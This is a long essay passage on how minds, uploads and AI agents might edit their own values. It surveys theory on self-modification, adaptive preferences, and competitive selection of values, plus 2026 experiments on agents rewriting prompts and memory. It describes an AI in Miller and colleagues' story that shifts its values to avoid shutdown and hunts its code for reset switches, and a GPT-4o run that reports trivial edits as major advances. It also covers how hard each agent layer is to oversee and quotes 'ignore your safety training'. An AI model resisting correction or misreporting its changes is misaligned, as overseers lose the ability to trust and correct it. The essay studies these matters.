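The bound also holds only on average over the ways events might go. In a case adapted from the paper, an agent edits itself to do the worst possible thing forever if a 1-in-10,000 event happens. It would then lose 99, but its average loss is only 0.0099, which is within its tolerance. If the event happens at the first step, the agent is ruined by the second step.

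### Who minds about step 918?

The growth comes from discounting. If the agent really cares so little about step 918, it has lost almost nothing by its own standard, and Tětek and colleagues accept that the decline then needn't worry anyone. But designers may build in discounting only because planning for the distant future is too hard to compute, even though they care a great deal about that future.

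A civilization that sets aside a thousand years for reflection presumably cares how that reflection ends, but a mind that discounts by 1% a year could reach the maximum loss before the thousand years are over, if each step is a year. Heavier discounting brings the maximum sooner. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent can lose at most 10, and it could lose all of it by step 67. At γ = 0.999, the maximum is 1,000, and the bound doesn't reach it until about step 11,500.

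These worst cases arise only if an agent uses up its whole tolerance on harm in the far future. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would do this, though they find even a much slower decline worrying. They also assume that the agent can edit itself in any way at any step, and that nobody outside can correct it. Real minds might have fewer chances to go wrong, but there is no guarantee that every error they make will be small.

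Knowing that it is fallible doesn't necessarily help the agent in the model, because its thinking about its own errors contains the same errors. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that could reason more accurately about its own limits would be more reluctant to edit itself.

### Gandhi and the pills

A mind can also change a great deal through edits that each seem worthwhile when it makes them. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) gives an example. Gandhi would refuse the murder pill, but someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. With 99% of his pacifism, he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives. He accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

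Suppose each pill pays Gandhi $1 million and removes one percentage point of his pacifism, and he values the harm of losing n points at n² × $100,000. Five pills would bring him $5 million and do $2.5 million of harm. A sixth would bring another $1 million but do another $1.1 million of harm, so he plans to stop at five.

But each Gandhi measures the harm by his current values. After the first pill, the sixth looks like only $900,000 of harm. After the second it looks like $700,000, and after the fifth, $100,000. The Gandhi deciding about the sixth pill is at 95%, and to him it is as good a bargain as the first pill was to the original. He takes it, perhaps planning to stop at 90%. If he takes all hundred, he will have collected $100 million for what the original Gandhi would have counted as $1 billion of harm.

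Each Gandhi judges the pill in front of him correctly, but the original Gandhi's plan to stop at five fails because he assumed that he would still be the one deciding. Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent makes the same mistake when it expects its present policy to survive an edit. If Gandhi foresaw the whole sequence and could not stop it partway, he should refuse the first pill, even though he would lose the $2.5 million that the first five pills were worth to him after subtracting the harm.

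Alexander suggests a Schelling fence. A Schelling point is an option that people settle on because it stands out, even if it is otherwise arbitrary, and a Schelling fence is one that someone commits in advance to defend. Gandhi might swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. After five pills, the 95% Gandhi will want to move the fence to 90%. With the figures above, five more pills are worth $2.5 million to him, so he must stand to lose more than that if he breaks his commitment. He must also still value what he would lose. A threat to shut down a peace campaign, for example, would deter him less with every pill.

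People can slide like this even when their final values stay the same. Alexander describes playing a computer game late at night when he has work in the morning. At midnight he values the next ten minutes of play far more than ten minutes of sleep, so he plays until 12:10, then makes the same choice again. He calls this hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to whatever comes next. Tětek and colleagues assume exponential discounting, under which preferences stay consistent over time, so their agents don't have this additional weakness.

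However, a long slide in values isn't proof of error. *Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013), a LessWrong post, describes a man who repeatedly revises his values to become more altruistic and ends up with values that many readers thought absurd. Readers disagreed about where he went wrong, with one picking the first step and another the last. A third imagined an eighteenth-century man who refuses rights to Black people because women might get them next. He would be right that the argument led there, but wrong to treat that as an objection.

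### A mind that wants several things

Gandhi knows what each pill will do to him. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* describes a messier situation. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity. People have conflicting wants, and they settle the conflicts by appealing to other wants they already have. They also mix up ends and means. Someone who drives to a shop only to buy food may, after a hundred trips, grow fond of the drive and miss it after moving away.

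An upload would inherit both problems. Suppose Ines's concern for hens is usually stronger than her wish for an easy life, but on one day in a hundred the reverse is true. If she can't edit herself, she neglects the hens on those days. If she can, and she deletes the concern the first time it is weaker, the chance that it lasts a year is 0.99<sup>365</sup>, or less than 3%, assuming the days are independent. In an ordinary mind, a want that is weaker today can be stronger tomorrow, but once Ines had deleted her concern for hens, she would no longer have it as a reason to undo the deletion.

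She might also delete something by mistake. If she thinks she visits the sanctuary only to check on the hens, she might remove her fondness for the visits and then find that they had become one of the things she lived for. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI agents to make similar edits to their curiosity. An agent that has come to reason explicitly about which information is worth having might see its curiosity as a crude substitute for that reasoning and remove it, unless it also valued being curious.

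People are poor judges of their own faults, too. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2016) cites a survey of 187,957 people in 11 European countries, who thought that words like "honest" and "faithful" described them better than words like "clever" and "wise". Someone who is sure she is honest is unlikely to look for faults in her honesty. If her conscience keeps bothering her, she may decide that her conscience is what needs repair.

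Addiction is the closest thing people now have to a mistaken edit that makes itself hard to undo. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call it a spiral of self-reinforcing changes. A person takes one step through foolishness, error or preference, and may then never be willing or able to turn back. In one respect this is worse than Gandhi's position, because his pills lower his resistance while the payment stays at a million dollars, whereas a drug can also make the next dose more attractive. Many addicts still want to stop, and some succeed, because their other desires have survived, but a value edit could remove those too.

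Chance may also matter a lot. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their outlook to a particular thought they had one day when they were about six, and who doubt they would have had the same thought later. If early edits shape later ones in this way, two copies of Ines that started on the same morning could end a thousand years of reflection with different values, even if neither had made an obvious mistake.

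### Would people edit out their cruelty?

Yudkowsky and Soares see little reason to believe the more hopeful view that people do cruel things largely because they can't easily change themselves, and that with better tools most would choose to be kinder. They grant that some people become kinder as they grow wiser, and that this is arguably the more common direction. But a serial killer who became cleverer and more disciplined would probably just be more dangerous, and they think there would be many more such exceptions if people could edit their own brains.

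*Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, defends something close to the hopeful view. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what a person would want if they knew more, were wiser and were more like the person they wished to be. According to the post, much of a dictator's apparent cruelty is what he has to do to keep power. Without that need, he would still have friends, people he loves and a sense of beauty that most humans share, and he would probably want a world full of happy people.

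Commenters replied that some people enjoy crushing others for its own sake. One gave the example of a zealot who wants sinners to burn in hell. If he wants this only because he thinks God does, he might stop if he learned that there was no God. But the wish may have become part of his picture of a just world, much as someone who drives to the shop can come to enjoy the drive itself. In that case, it would outlast his belief in God.

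Even if the post is right about Putin, its claim is about how he would reflect under ideal conditions, with access to any fact he wants and nobody threatening him. Someone with a bad temper who can edit their own values is in a different position, because they could make the edits while angry.

Sun and Goodwin (2020), in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, asked 800 people how much they wanted to change various traits in themselves, and asked 958 others who knew them well how much they wanted those people to change. Both groups wanted less change in moral traits such as honesty, compassion and fairness than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness, even after the researchers allowed for how much of each trait people already had.

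Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, give the hopeful view more support. They asked 2,792 German-speaking and 6,787 English-speaking adults about 24 good traits, including kindness, and on average people wanted more of each. But how much people wanted to change a trait depended on its connection with well-being, not its moral value. *What's in It for Me?* (2025) likewise attributes people's low interest in moral improvement to their belief that it would reduce their well-being.

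The hope depends most on people who are cruel now, and for them the evidence is less encouraging. If cruel people mostly wished they weren't, those with the most callous traits should be the keenest to lose them. Gander and Wagner report that earlier research found no such pattern for psychopathy or narcissism, and that people higher in Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, tended to be keener to increase it or less keen to reduce it.

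People may also dislike direct editing as a method of changing values. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* (2021) describes an American study in which 293 people read about a 13-year-old bully who was offered either a pill or a video game to increase his empathy. The participants disapproved of biomedical means but were open to non-biomedical ones, and a direct edit seems closer to the pill.

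None of these people had an editing tool, so their answers may be a poor guide to what they would do with one. Together, the answers suggest that most people would make themselves a little kinder if they had to give up nothing for it, but would reduce their anxiety first. For someone like Ines, whose anxiety is partly about hens, reducing it could undo the effect of making herself kinder.

There is even less reason for this hope with AI agents, which may not have the human mixture of spite and sympathy for reflection to sort out. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one AI that keeps making overconfident predictions about biology experiments and another that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. The first has a reason to correct itself, because bad predictions get in the way of almost any goal. The second can see that wanting giant cheesecakes leads to giant cheesecakes, so by its own standard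 it has nothing to fix. To have a reason to change, it would need another goal that conflicted with baking them, and its makers might not have given it one.

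## Why might minds adopt convenient values?

A mind that keeps failing to get what it wants can keep trying, put up with the frustration or, if it has the tools, edit itself to want something it can get. Editing may well take the least effort, and it works immediately. An AI that wants giant cheesecakes and can bake them lacks this motive for changing its goal.

People already do something like this without any tools, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether it is wisdom or defeat.

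### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a hungry fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fox as a model for adaptive preferences, which are wants that have narrowed to what seems available without the person noticing. Elster saw them as a problem for utilitarianism, which judges a social arrangement by how far it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, fencing off the vine does the fox no harm, because he no longer wants grapes. But he stopped wanting them because he was convinced he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest is a poor reason to fence off the vine.

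Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which someone sees that her options are limited and deliberately trains herself to want things she can have. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, reports two differences that Elster noticed. The unconscious process tends to overshoot, so that people end up wanting even less than they could get, while a planner can adjust her desires more precisely. The unconscious process also usually works by making people think less of what they can't have, while a planner usually learns to enjoy what she can have.

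A value edit looks like character planning with better tools, since Ines would know what she was changing and could choose by how much. But Colburn doubts that being deliberate is what makes character planning acceptable. He discusses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she had no such disobedient wants. With an editing tool she could knowingly remove her reluctance in a minute, yet her wish to be rid of it may itself be an adaptation to having no alternative.

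Colburn's own answer is that adaptive preferences are bad because their causes are covert, meaning that they work only while the person is unaware of them. The fox can't think "I call these grapes sour because I can't reach them" and still believe they are sour. Colburn also uses the example of a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. The audience think they want ice cream because it is nice. If someone tells them about the frames, they must either find another reason to want it or disown the craving.

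A value edit passes this test too easily. If Ines sets her concern for hens to zero and reads about the edit in a log a year later, her concern stays at zero, because it never depended on her not knowing about the edit. Colburn need not approve of the edit, since he says that deciding for oneself requires the absence of covert influence, but doesn't say that this is sufficient. But openness gives less protection here than it does among humans, whose character planning is slow and incomplete, so they usually keep enough of the old desire to object to the change.

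Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that the difference lies instead in the result, since character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. On this view, the fox may still like ripe grapes in general but has turned against this bunch. After a hasty edit, Ines would similarly believe that suffering matters and that hens suffer, but not care about hens. She could become coherent again by restoring that concern, or by ceasing to care about suffering at all, which might take no more effort and would do far more damage than the first edit.

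### When is it sensible to want less?

Some philosophers argue that many adaptive preferences are perfectly rational, and that we can identify the bad ones by asking whether the person endorses the preference when she thinks about it. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone when judged from one point in time and unobjectionable when judged from another, because some experiences transform the person who has them.

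Suppose Ines used to love swimming in the cold sea. As an upload she has no body, and every simulated sea has disappointed her. After a few years she edits out the craving and takes up chess. It is hard to see what she has done wrong, since the loss affects only her, nobody can give her the sea back, and she looked for a substitute first.

Now suppose that she edits away her concern about poverty because she can do so little about it. She wanted the poor to have enough to eat, and the edit doesn't bring that any closer. The limit on what she can do could also change, unlike the loss of her body. Imagine a society of 1,000 minds, in which 600 care about poverty and a reform will pass if 400 press for it. Each of the 600 can truthfully say that her own voice will almost certainly not decide the matter. If half of them edit away the concern for that reason, only 300 remain, and the reform fails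 because of edits made on the assumption that the outcome was beyond their control.

Poor digital minds could edit their values too. Suppose Tomas, another upload, earns just enough to rent the hardware he runs on, so he deletes his wish for free time. He feels better, and it would be harsh to blame him, since he has no other relief. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a chapter on the theory that lives should be judged by what people are able to do and be, describes how humans already adapt to bad circumstances and report more wellbeing than those circumstances warrant. Tomas's employer could now cite his contentment as a reason not to raise his pay.

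Humans can adapt only so far. Hunger, for example, keeps hurting. But a digital mind with good enough tools could adapt to almost anything. A society of such minds could report complete satisfaction under any arrangement, so its satisfaction would be no evidence that one arrangement was better than another, and a civilization in the middle of a long reflection would badly want such evidence.

Minds that edit out desires they can't satisfy are also slow to notice when circumstances improve. A fox that stops wanting grapes because it can't reach them has no reason to keep checking the vine, so it may miss a bunch that later falls.

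### Bostrom's four exceptions

A mind's own frustration can push it to change its values, and so can other minds. Other minds are the source of the pressure in two of the four situations in which Bostrom thinks an agent might change its final goals on purpose.

One reason a mind might adopt convenient values is what Nick Bostrom calls social signaling. If others can perceive an agent's goals, they will use those goals to predict its behavior, so the agent may benefit from having goals that make a good impression. A trader who can't persuade anyone that she will deliver might make keeping her agreements a final goal and let her partners verify that she has this goal.

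Others may also have preferences about what an agent wants, regardless of what it does. Bostrom calls these social preferences. An old friend of Ines's raises sheep for slaughter, and it hurts him that she disapproves. Her silence wouldn't comfort him, because he wants her not to mind, but she could edit her values to please him. A mind could also edit its values out of spite, as when a dissident makes herself love a banned poet because the censor wants nobody to.

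An agent can also have preferences about its own goals. Bostrom mentions an agent whose final goal is to become motivated by compassion. His human example is someone who decides to have a child. She may not like children much or value this one yet, but she expects to value it for its own sake once it arrives. She might want that because she wants to be someone who cares about another person that way.

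The remaining exception involves storage. A mind may delete a value that rarely affects its decisions if storing and processing it takes too many resources. Suppose an upload who audits shipping accounts uses 1 unit of resources a year to run the part of her mind that cares about wild animals. Each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that she will face a decision in which that concern matters, and a good decision would be worth 500 units to her. The concern is worth 0.5 units a year, less than the 1 unit it uses, so she deletes it. Her calculation is sound, but the deletion could be disastrous before a long reflection. Questions such as whether to seed other planets with wildlife almost never come up in an auditor's work, and a mind that deletes the values it seldom uses will lose the ones it needs to answer them.

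### Promises that others can check

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the signaling case through a game. One player would gain by promising a reward for good treatment, but would have no reason to give it once it had been treated well. The following version uses invented figures.

A farmer can build a better barn at a cost of 3. Ines values the barn at 10, for the hens' sake, and offers to pay the farmer 4 when it is finished. But once the barn stands, the hens will have it whether she pays or not, and she could spend the 4 on other hens. The farmer sees this and doesn't build, so she gets 0. Suppose she edits herself so that breaking her word is as bad to her as losing 5, and shows him the edit. Paying will then leave her with 10 − 4 = 6, and cheating with 10 − 5 = 5. She will pay, so he builds,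 and she gains 6 by her old values.

Any dislike above 4 would have been enough. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents doesn't cover this edit, because the farmer treats Ines differently for having made it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) likewise lists an exception to the rule that agents preserve their goals, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts.

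According to Miller and colleagues, most cases of this kind meet three conditions. The agent expects the change to leave it better off as judged by its old values, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe what it values. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it doesn't care how they treat it, so it can keep its goals as they are.

The same device works against threats. Omohundro had already suggested that an agent might deter attackers by giving itself a taste for costly revenge and then revealing it. Miller and colleagues open their paper with a short story about an AI that worries about blackmail. Someone could threaten to kill people it cares about unless it changes its values, so it gives itself an enormous dislike of giving in and makes sure potential blackmailers know.

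People manage without such edits partly because they have reputations to lose. Miller and colleagues point out that a reputation is worth less to a mind that can edit itself. If Ines cheated the farmer in public, she could win back everyone's trust the next day by installing a verified dislike of cheating. Because she would lose less by cheating, people have less reason to rely on her reputation and will want to see the edit first. The ability to back promises with edits therefore makes ordinary promises less credible, and minds that would rather not edit themselves may find that others no longer put much trust in their promises.

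### What an employer could ask for

Employers who would like their staff to love the company now have to settle for good behaviour, because they can't inspect feelings. If they could, they might ask for more. Suppose Ines, a digital mind, applies to keep the books at a meat company, which fears she will leak what she sees. An edit that made her keep confidences would be enough to prevent that. But the company may prefer that she stop caring about hens altogether, because it could then put her in any department without watching her. If most applicants agree to this edit, refusing it starts to look suspicious. As more of them give up their concern for hens, it becomes harder for Ines to keep hers and still find work, although nobody has lied to her or threatened her.

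Her concern for the hens might even give her a reason to delete it. She earns 50,000 a year and gives 5,000 to the sanctuaries, and the company offers 80,000. Before the edit, she could sign a binding contract to give a tenth of her salary for life, so the sanctuaries would get 8,000. Judged by what the hens receive, she should take the job and the edit. But the contract can't replace her attention. If a sanctuary started neglecting its birds ten years later, the old Ines would have noticed and moved her money.

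The edit would probably also outlast the job. In Miller and colleagues' story, the AI starts out wanting only paperclips, then gives equal weight to its programmers' wishes and later to humanity's welfare, so that people will not turn it off. When it becomes strong enough to ignore everyone, it has no wish to go back, because it now cares about people. It even searches its own code for any hidden switch its earlier self might have planted to restore the old goal. That is good for the people in the story, but if the meat company went bankrupt, Ines would still be indifferent to hens, and her reasons for protecting her values would now apply to that indifference.

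### Who gets copied

Convenient values can also take over a population in which no one edits their own values. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) tries to forecast a society of "ems", Hanson's word for uploads, by assuming that emulation is cheap and applying standard results from economics and other fields. In this society, companies can train one em for a job and copy it a million times. Hanson expects that by the time about 1,000 people have been scanned and about 1,000 useful small changes to minds are available, competition will have pushed almost all wages to within a factor of about four of the cost of running an em.

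At wages like that, small differences in productivity determine which ems can afford to exist. Hanson expects most income to go to the thousand most productive "clans", a clan being all the copies of one person. A typical em would work perhaps twelve hours of its subjective day. Compared with people in rich countries now, ems would care more about work, order, honour and religion, and less about leisure, sharing and variety.

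Hanson doesn't expect editing to produce much of this. He thinks minds are too complex for anyone to redesign them beyond a limited set of tweaks, though these might weaken an em's inclination towards art, sex or parenting. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with Horgan, he said that ems would have mostly the same range of desires as humans, including some that were no longer useful, and that most ems would descend from a few hundred people. Selection would happen largely through the choice of those people. Hardly anyone would copy an upload who loved long holidays, for example, even if she kept that love all her life.

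The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2016), thinks Hanson has underestimated his own argument. He expects companies that copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity to choose humble, uncomplaining workaholics with hardly any personal life. He concludes that most of Hanson's detailed picture is roughly the opposite of what would happen. Hanson's ems tend to be married, religious and extraverted, because productive people now tend to be. With billions of candidates for a few hundred places, employers could look for very unusual people, which favours Caplan. But extremely meek people may tend to lack initiative, and no one knows how many are exceptions.

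Hanson also assumed that ems would arrive before other AI was halfway to human ability, which now looks unlikely. But the argument about copying doesn't depend on that assumption, and Carl Shulman made a similar case about intelligent software in general in a 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

### Superorganisms

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour a willingness to die for the group. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

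Such a group would have several advantages. People's productivity varies a lot with tiredness, boredom and distraction. A superorganism could save the state of a worker at her most productive, run a copy of it whenever a short job came up, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would consent to being deleted, whereas uploads who cared about their own survival would try to escape.

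A group could get reliable loyalty by exhaustively testing one saved mind, with staged temptations and direct inspection of its software, and then copying it. Because experience might change a copy's values, each copy would agree to be deleted after a limited time. This is a very effective way to keep values stable, but a copy that began to doubt the group's aims would be deleted before it had thought its doubts through.

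Shulman argues that when wages are near subsistence, even a modest advantage would let such groups outbid everyone else for computing power. A country could ban them, but a rival that allowed them might grow so much faster that it came to dominate. The rival might also be more willing to fight. In his example, striking first would destroy the enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Individuals who value their own lives would see this as a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would see it as a loss of copies that it could soon replace.

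In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that shared values have serious drawbacks. Species and human organisations often achieve strong loyalty in small units, such as a team or a firm, but much less in nations. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge that learning into one mind, so a group that keeps resetting everyone to the same saved state would innovate less. Evolution has already selected strongly for loyalty to small teams in humans, so increasing loyalty further would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility. Contracts and property rights could also secure most of the gains from shared values. For example, a brain emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for itself.

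Hanson makes the stronger case about how large a superorganism would grow. Shulman's argument doesn't establish a size, and the loss of innovation should limit growth. They disagree less about values than they seem to. Hanson concedes that there would be some selection for ems who peacefully accept terms such as deletion, though probably much less than a superorganism would need. On either view, minds that strongly object to being deleted leave fewer copies.

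### How a small advantage takes over

A very small advantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose that 1% of copies hold some value, such as not minding overtime, and that minds with this value spread 1% faster in each round of copying. After n rounds, the proportion of minds that hold it is

0.01 × 1.01<sup>n</sup> / (0.01 × 1.01<sup>n</sup> + 0.99).

| Rounds of copying | Share holding the value |
|---|---|
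| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7% |
| 250 | 10.8% |
| 500 | 59.4% |
| 750 | 94.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% |

The value seems to spread very little in the first hundred rounds. It reaches half the population at about round 462, and by round 1,000 only one mind in two hundred lacks it. This can happen without any mind being persuaded of anything. At one round a week, 1,000 rounds would take about nineteen years.

This result holds only under several conditions. Copies have to inherit the value reliably. If one holder in a thousand lost it in each round, its share would level off at about 90%. If one in a hundred lost it, the losses would slightly outweigh the 1% advantage and the value would never spread. The advantage must also persist as the value becomes common. Willingness to work overtime, for example, might earn a premium while it is rare but nothing once every applicant has it. Nothing else that affects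 copying can work against the value, so one that only poor programmers held would lose. Nobody can be limiting the number of copies. And the value has to start out in enough minds that bad luck doesn't wipe it out early.

Real populations would probably break one or more of these conditions, so the 99.5% figure is not a forecast. But self-editing makes some of the conditions easier to meet. A mind that can lock a value in place will pass it on more reliably. Minds can also copy values they see prospering, which spreads those values faster than reproduction alone. Miller and colleagues suggest that this might end with many powerful AIs wanting nearly the same thing, if they are competing and can barely survive. Each can gain a little by trading a bit more of its original values for ones that make others treat it well.

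### Will values and competition decouple?

People disagree about whether this pressure would ever end. Some expect competition to stop shaping values once agents can make their own values permanent. A patient agent knows that enjoying itself now would put it at a disadvantage, so it can behave exactly as the most ruthless competitor would, gather resources, and spend them on what it cares about once the competition is over. Ines, for example, could work as hard as any workaholic for a century and then give everything to the hens. If every agent can do this, competition selects for good strategy but not for particular values.

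But Ines would have to keep her values for that century, and so would all her copies and successors. Making sure of that takes effort, which a rival can avoid if it is happy for any successor to prosper, whatever that successor values. Suppose the checks slow careful lineages enough that careless rivals grow 1% faster each round. By the same calculation as in the table, careful minds would fall from 99% of the population to 0.5% in a thousand rounds, even though their strategy was excellent in every other way.

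The strength of this pressure depends on how hard it is to check whether a redesigned mind has kept its values. Exact copying is easy and preserves values, but the copy is no more capable than the original, so the gains from redesign go to whoever takes the risk. Shulman expects competition to force widespread adoption of alterations that raise productivity, even if they increase the risk of insanity or a change of values. The temptation to take that risk would be greatest where there is unclaimed territory or a new technology to exploit, and careful minds would do better where growth had slowed.

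A mind whose successors don't keep its values leaves fewer minds like itself, so selection doesn't simply favour minds that are careless about preserving their values. It may favour minds with moderately stable values. History slightly supports this, since the most powerful societies today are not those that control their members' opinions most strictly. But no society has yet been able to check opinions easily, so the comparison may not apply to digital minds.

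A world government, firm agreements among the leading powers, or weapons that made defence much easier than attack might also stop the competition. Shulman describes how his superorganisms could police a treaty. Each side would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, and any inspector could raise the alarm publicly with messages too short to hide codes. The teams would regularly return to their saved states so that they couldn't carry military secrets home. He thinks that enough such agreements could merge into a single global authority, and that emulations would probably want one to escape the competition. Sceptics answer that factions would still compete inside any such authority, and that an authority that suppressed all rivalry might decay.

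In Overcoming Bias' *Earth a status report*, Hanson accepts that his descendants will go on competing and that evolution will change them, including their values where necessary, and he doesn't regard this as a disaster. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more worried. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, he asks whether good values are at an inherent disadvantage against "locust-like" value systems, which care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. For example, a mind that wants beautiful places to exist has to leave unused some resources that a locust-like mind would consume.

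One commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation, but thought that serious countermeasures would be necessary if attackers in space had too much of an advantage. MacAskill's fear that early settlers could hold their star systems forever also depends on whether attack or defence is easier. If defence is easy, both good and bad values can survive in the territory their holders control.

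Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed separating deliberation from competition, but this could come too late to help. If a civilization separated the two only after twenty years of free copying, most of those deliberating would be copies of whichever minds had spread fastest.

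## What do present AI systems show?

Some AI agents already rewrite the instructions that guide them and choose what to remember, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers began to measure the effects. Nobody can yet observe a digital mind editing its final values.

These agents are language models, not uploads. Developers train them on huge amounts of text, train them further to behave as assistants, and then connect them to tools. It is unclear whether they have final values at all. Researchers can measure only what the agents do and what they write about themselves, so we can learn more from the results about mechanisms that many software minds might share, such as memories that preserve old habits, than about what an upload like Ines would want.

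### Which parts can change

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) divides a persistent agent, one that keeps running and remembers earlier work, into five layers. The first two are pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities, and post-training, which gives it its habits as an assistant, including what it refuses to do. The third is a self-description, a text the agent reads before it acts, and the fourth is its memory of earlier work. The fifth is any later changes to its weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.

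The scores below run from 0 to 1, except in the last column, where they can go above 1. They are Tallam's illustrations, not measurements.

| Layer | Can the agent change it? | Speed of change | Visibility | Reversibility | Difficulty of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Post-training | No | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | Yes, if it can write to the file | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
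| Memory | Yes, if it chooses what to store | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Later weight changes | Only if it can run or feed its own training | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The last column comes from a formula:

difficulty = speed × influence × (1 − reversibility) / (visibility + 0.05).

Influence is how strongly a layer affects what the agent does. Tallam gives memory an influence of 0.8, so memory's difficulty is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.65 / 0.6 ≈ 0.61. A self-description changes faster than memory, but anyone can read it, compare it with an older version and restore that version, so its difficulty is only 0.02.

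The self-description is the layer that today's agents can edit most easily, but post-training usually has more influence on their conduct. An agent that wrote "ignore your safety training" into its own file would probably go on refusing the same requests. The edit would change the text it rereads before every action without changing the dispositions it got from training. Ines, by contrast, could open the record of her preferences and set her concern for hens to zero.

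### Undoing an edit

Tallam also tested whether restoring an old self-description restores the old behaviour. The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, began with instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced these with instructions to be decisive and keep caveats few, let the agent build up memories, and then put the original text back. A second model rated how hasty the agent's answers were, from 1 to 7, on five workplace problems, such as whether to install an urgent security patch.

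| Agent | Haste |
|---|---|
| Careful description, no memories | 2.0 |
| Hasty description, no memories | 7.0 |
| Hasty description, with memories | 7.0 |
| Careful description restored, memories kept | 5.4 |

The edit raised the score by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points remained after Tallam reversed the edit. The ratio, 3.4 / 5 = 0.68, measures hysteresis, which is how much of a change remains after its cause is gone.

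This was a small experiment with one family of models, and it didn't test whether an agent that had kept the careful description throughout would also have become hasty after reading the same messages. The memories came from messages in which users asked for speed and few caveats, so those requests might explain the result instead of the edit. Either way, someone who checked only the restored file would have been wrong about how the agent behaved. Ines could have the same problem if she restored her concern for hens after ten years without it, because she would still have the habits and opinions she had formed while she didn't care. Loading a complete old copy of herself would remove those, along with everything else she had learned since.

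### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models write their own system prompt, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new one, test it in conversations, and then either adopt it or declare that no more changes were needed. Stroganov asked the models to make themselves better in some runs and happier in others, and set no goal in the rest. Each model had three runs of each kind, for 54 in total, most with a limit of 20 rounds.

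| Model | Runs that it chose to end, out of 9 | Share of its own drafts that it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4% |

How often models ended a run also depended on the task. They ended 83% of the runs that had no goal, 50% of those about happiness and 39% of those about improvement. GPT-5.1 ended every run that had no goal but none in which the goal was its own happiness. In the happiness runs, its prompt grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800, as it kept adding permissions for itself to have positive states.

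Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds, and the model was still revising its prompt at the end. The prompt stayed at around 200 to 300 words, but typically about 30% of its distinct words were new each round. At round 50 the model described its latest revision as a major advance in empathy and ethics, when it had mostly swapped adjectives and section labels, for example "Adaptive" for "Dynamic". A log of the model's stated reasons would have listed a hundred improvements in a row. So requiring minds to record why they edit themselves would not be enough unless someone also checked the reasons against the edits.

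More reassuringly, all six models kept writing the same few values into their prompts, mainly honesty, clarity and curiosity, and these survived even the 101-round run. But Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not how the models then behaved. The models also couldn't change their own post-training, which probably gave them those values. An agent that can rewrite only its prompt will keep writing "honesty" there if its training leads it to, so the result tells us little about a mind that could change its training as well.

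*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes agents that improve their own code while following different statements of values, such as one favouring openness and another favouring conservation. When the agents could also revise those statements in every round, the differences between them on a programming benchmark shrank to roughly a third. Perhaps they all moved towards whatever values scored well, which would be a small example of Miller and colleagues' suggestion that competing AIs might come to want nearly the same thing. Or they might have weakened their original statements until these made little difference to their work.

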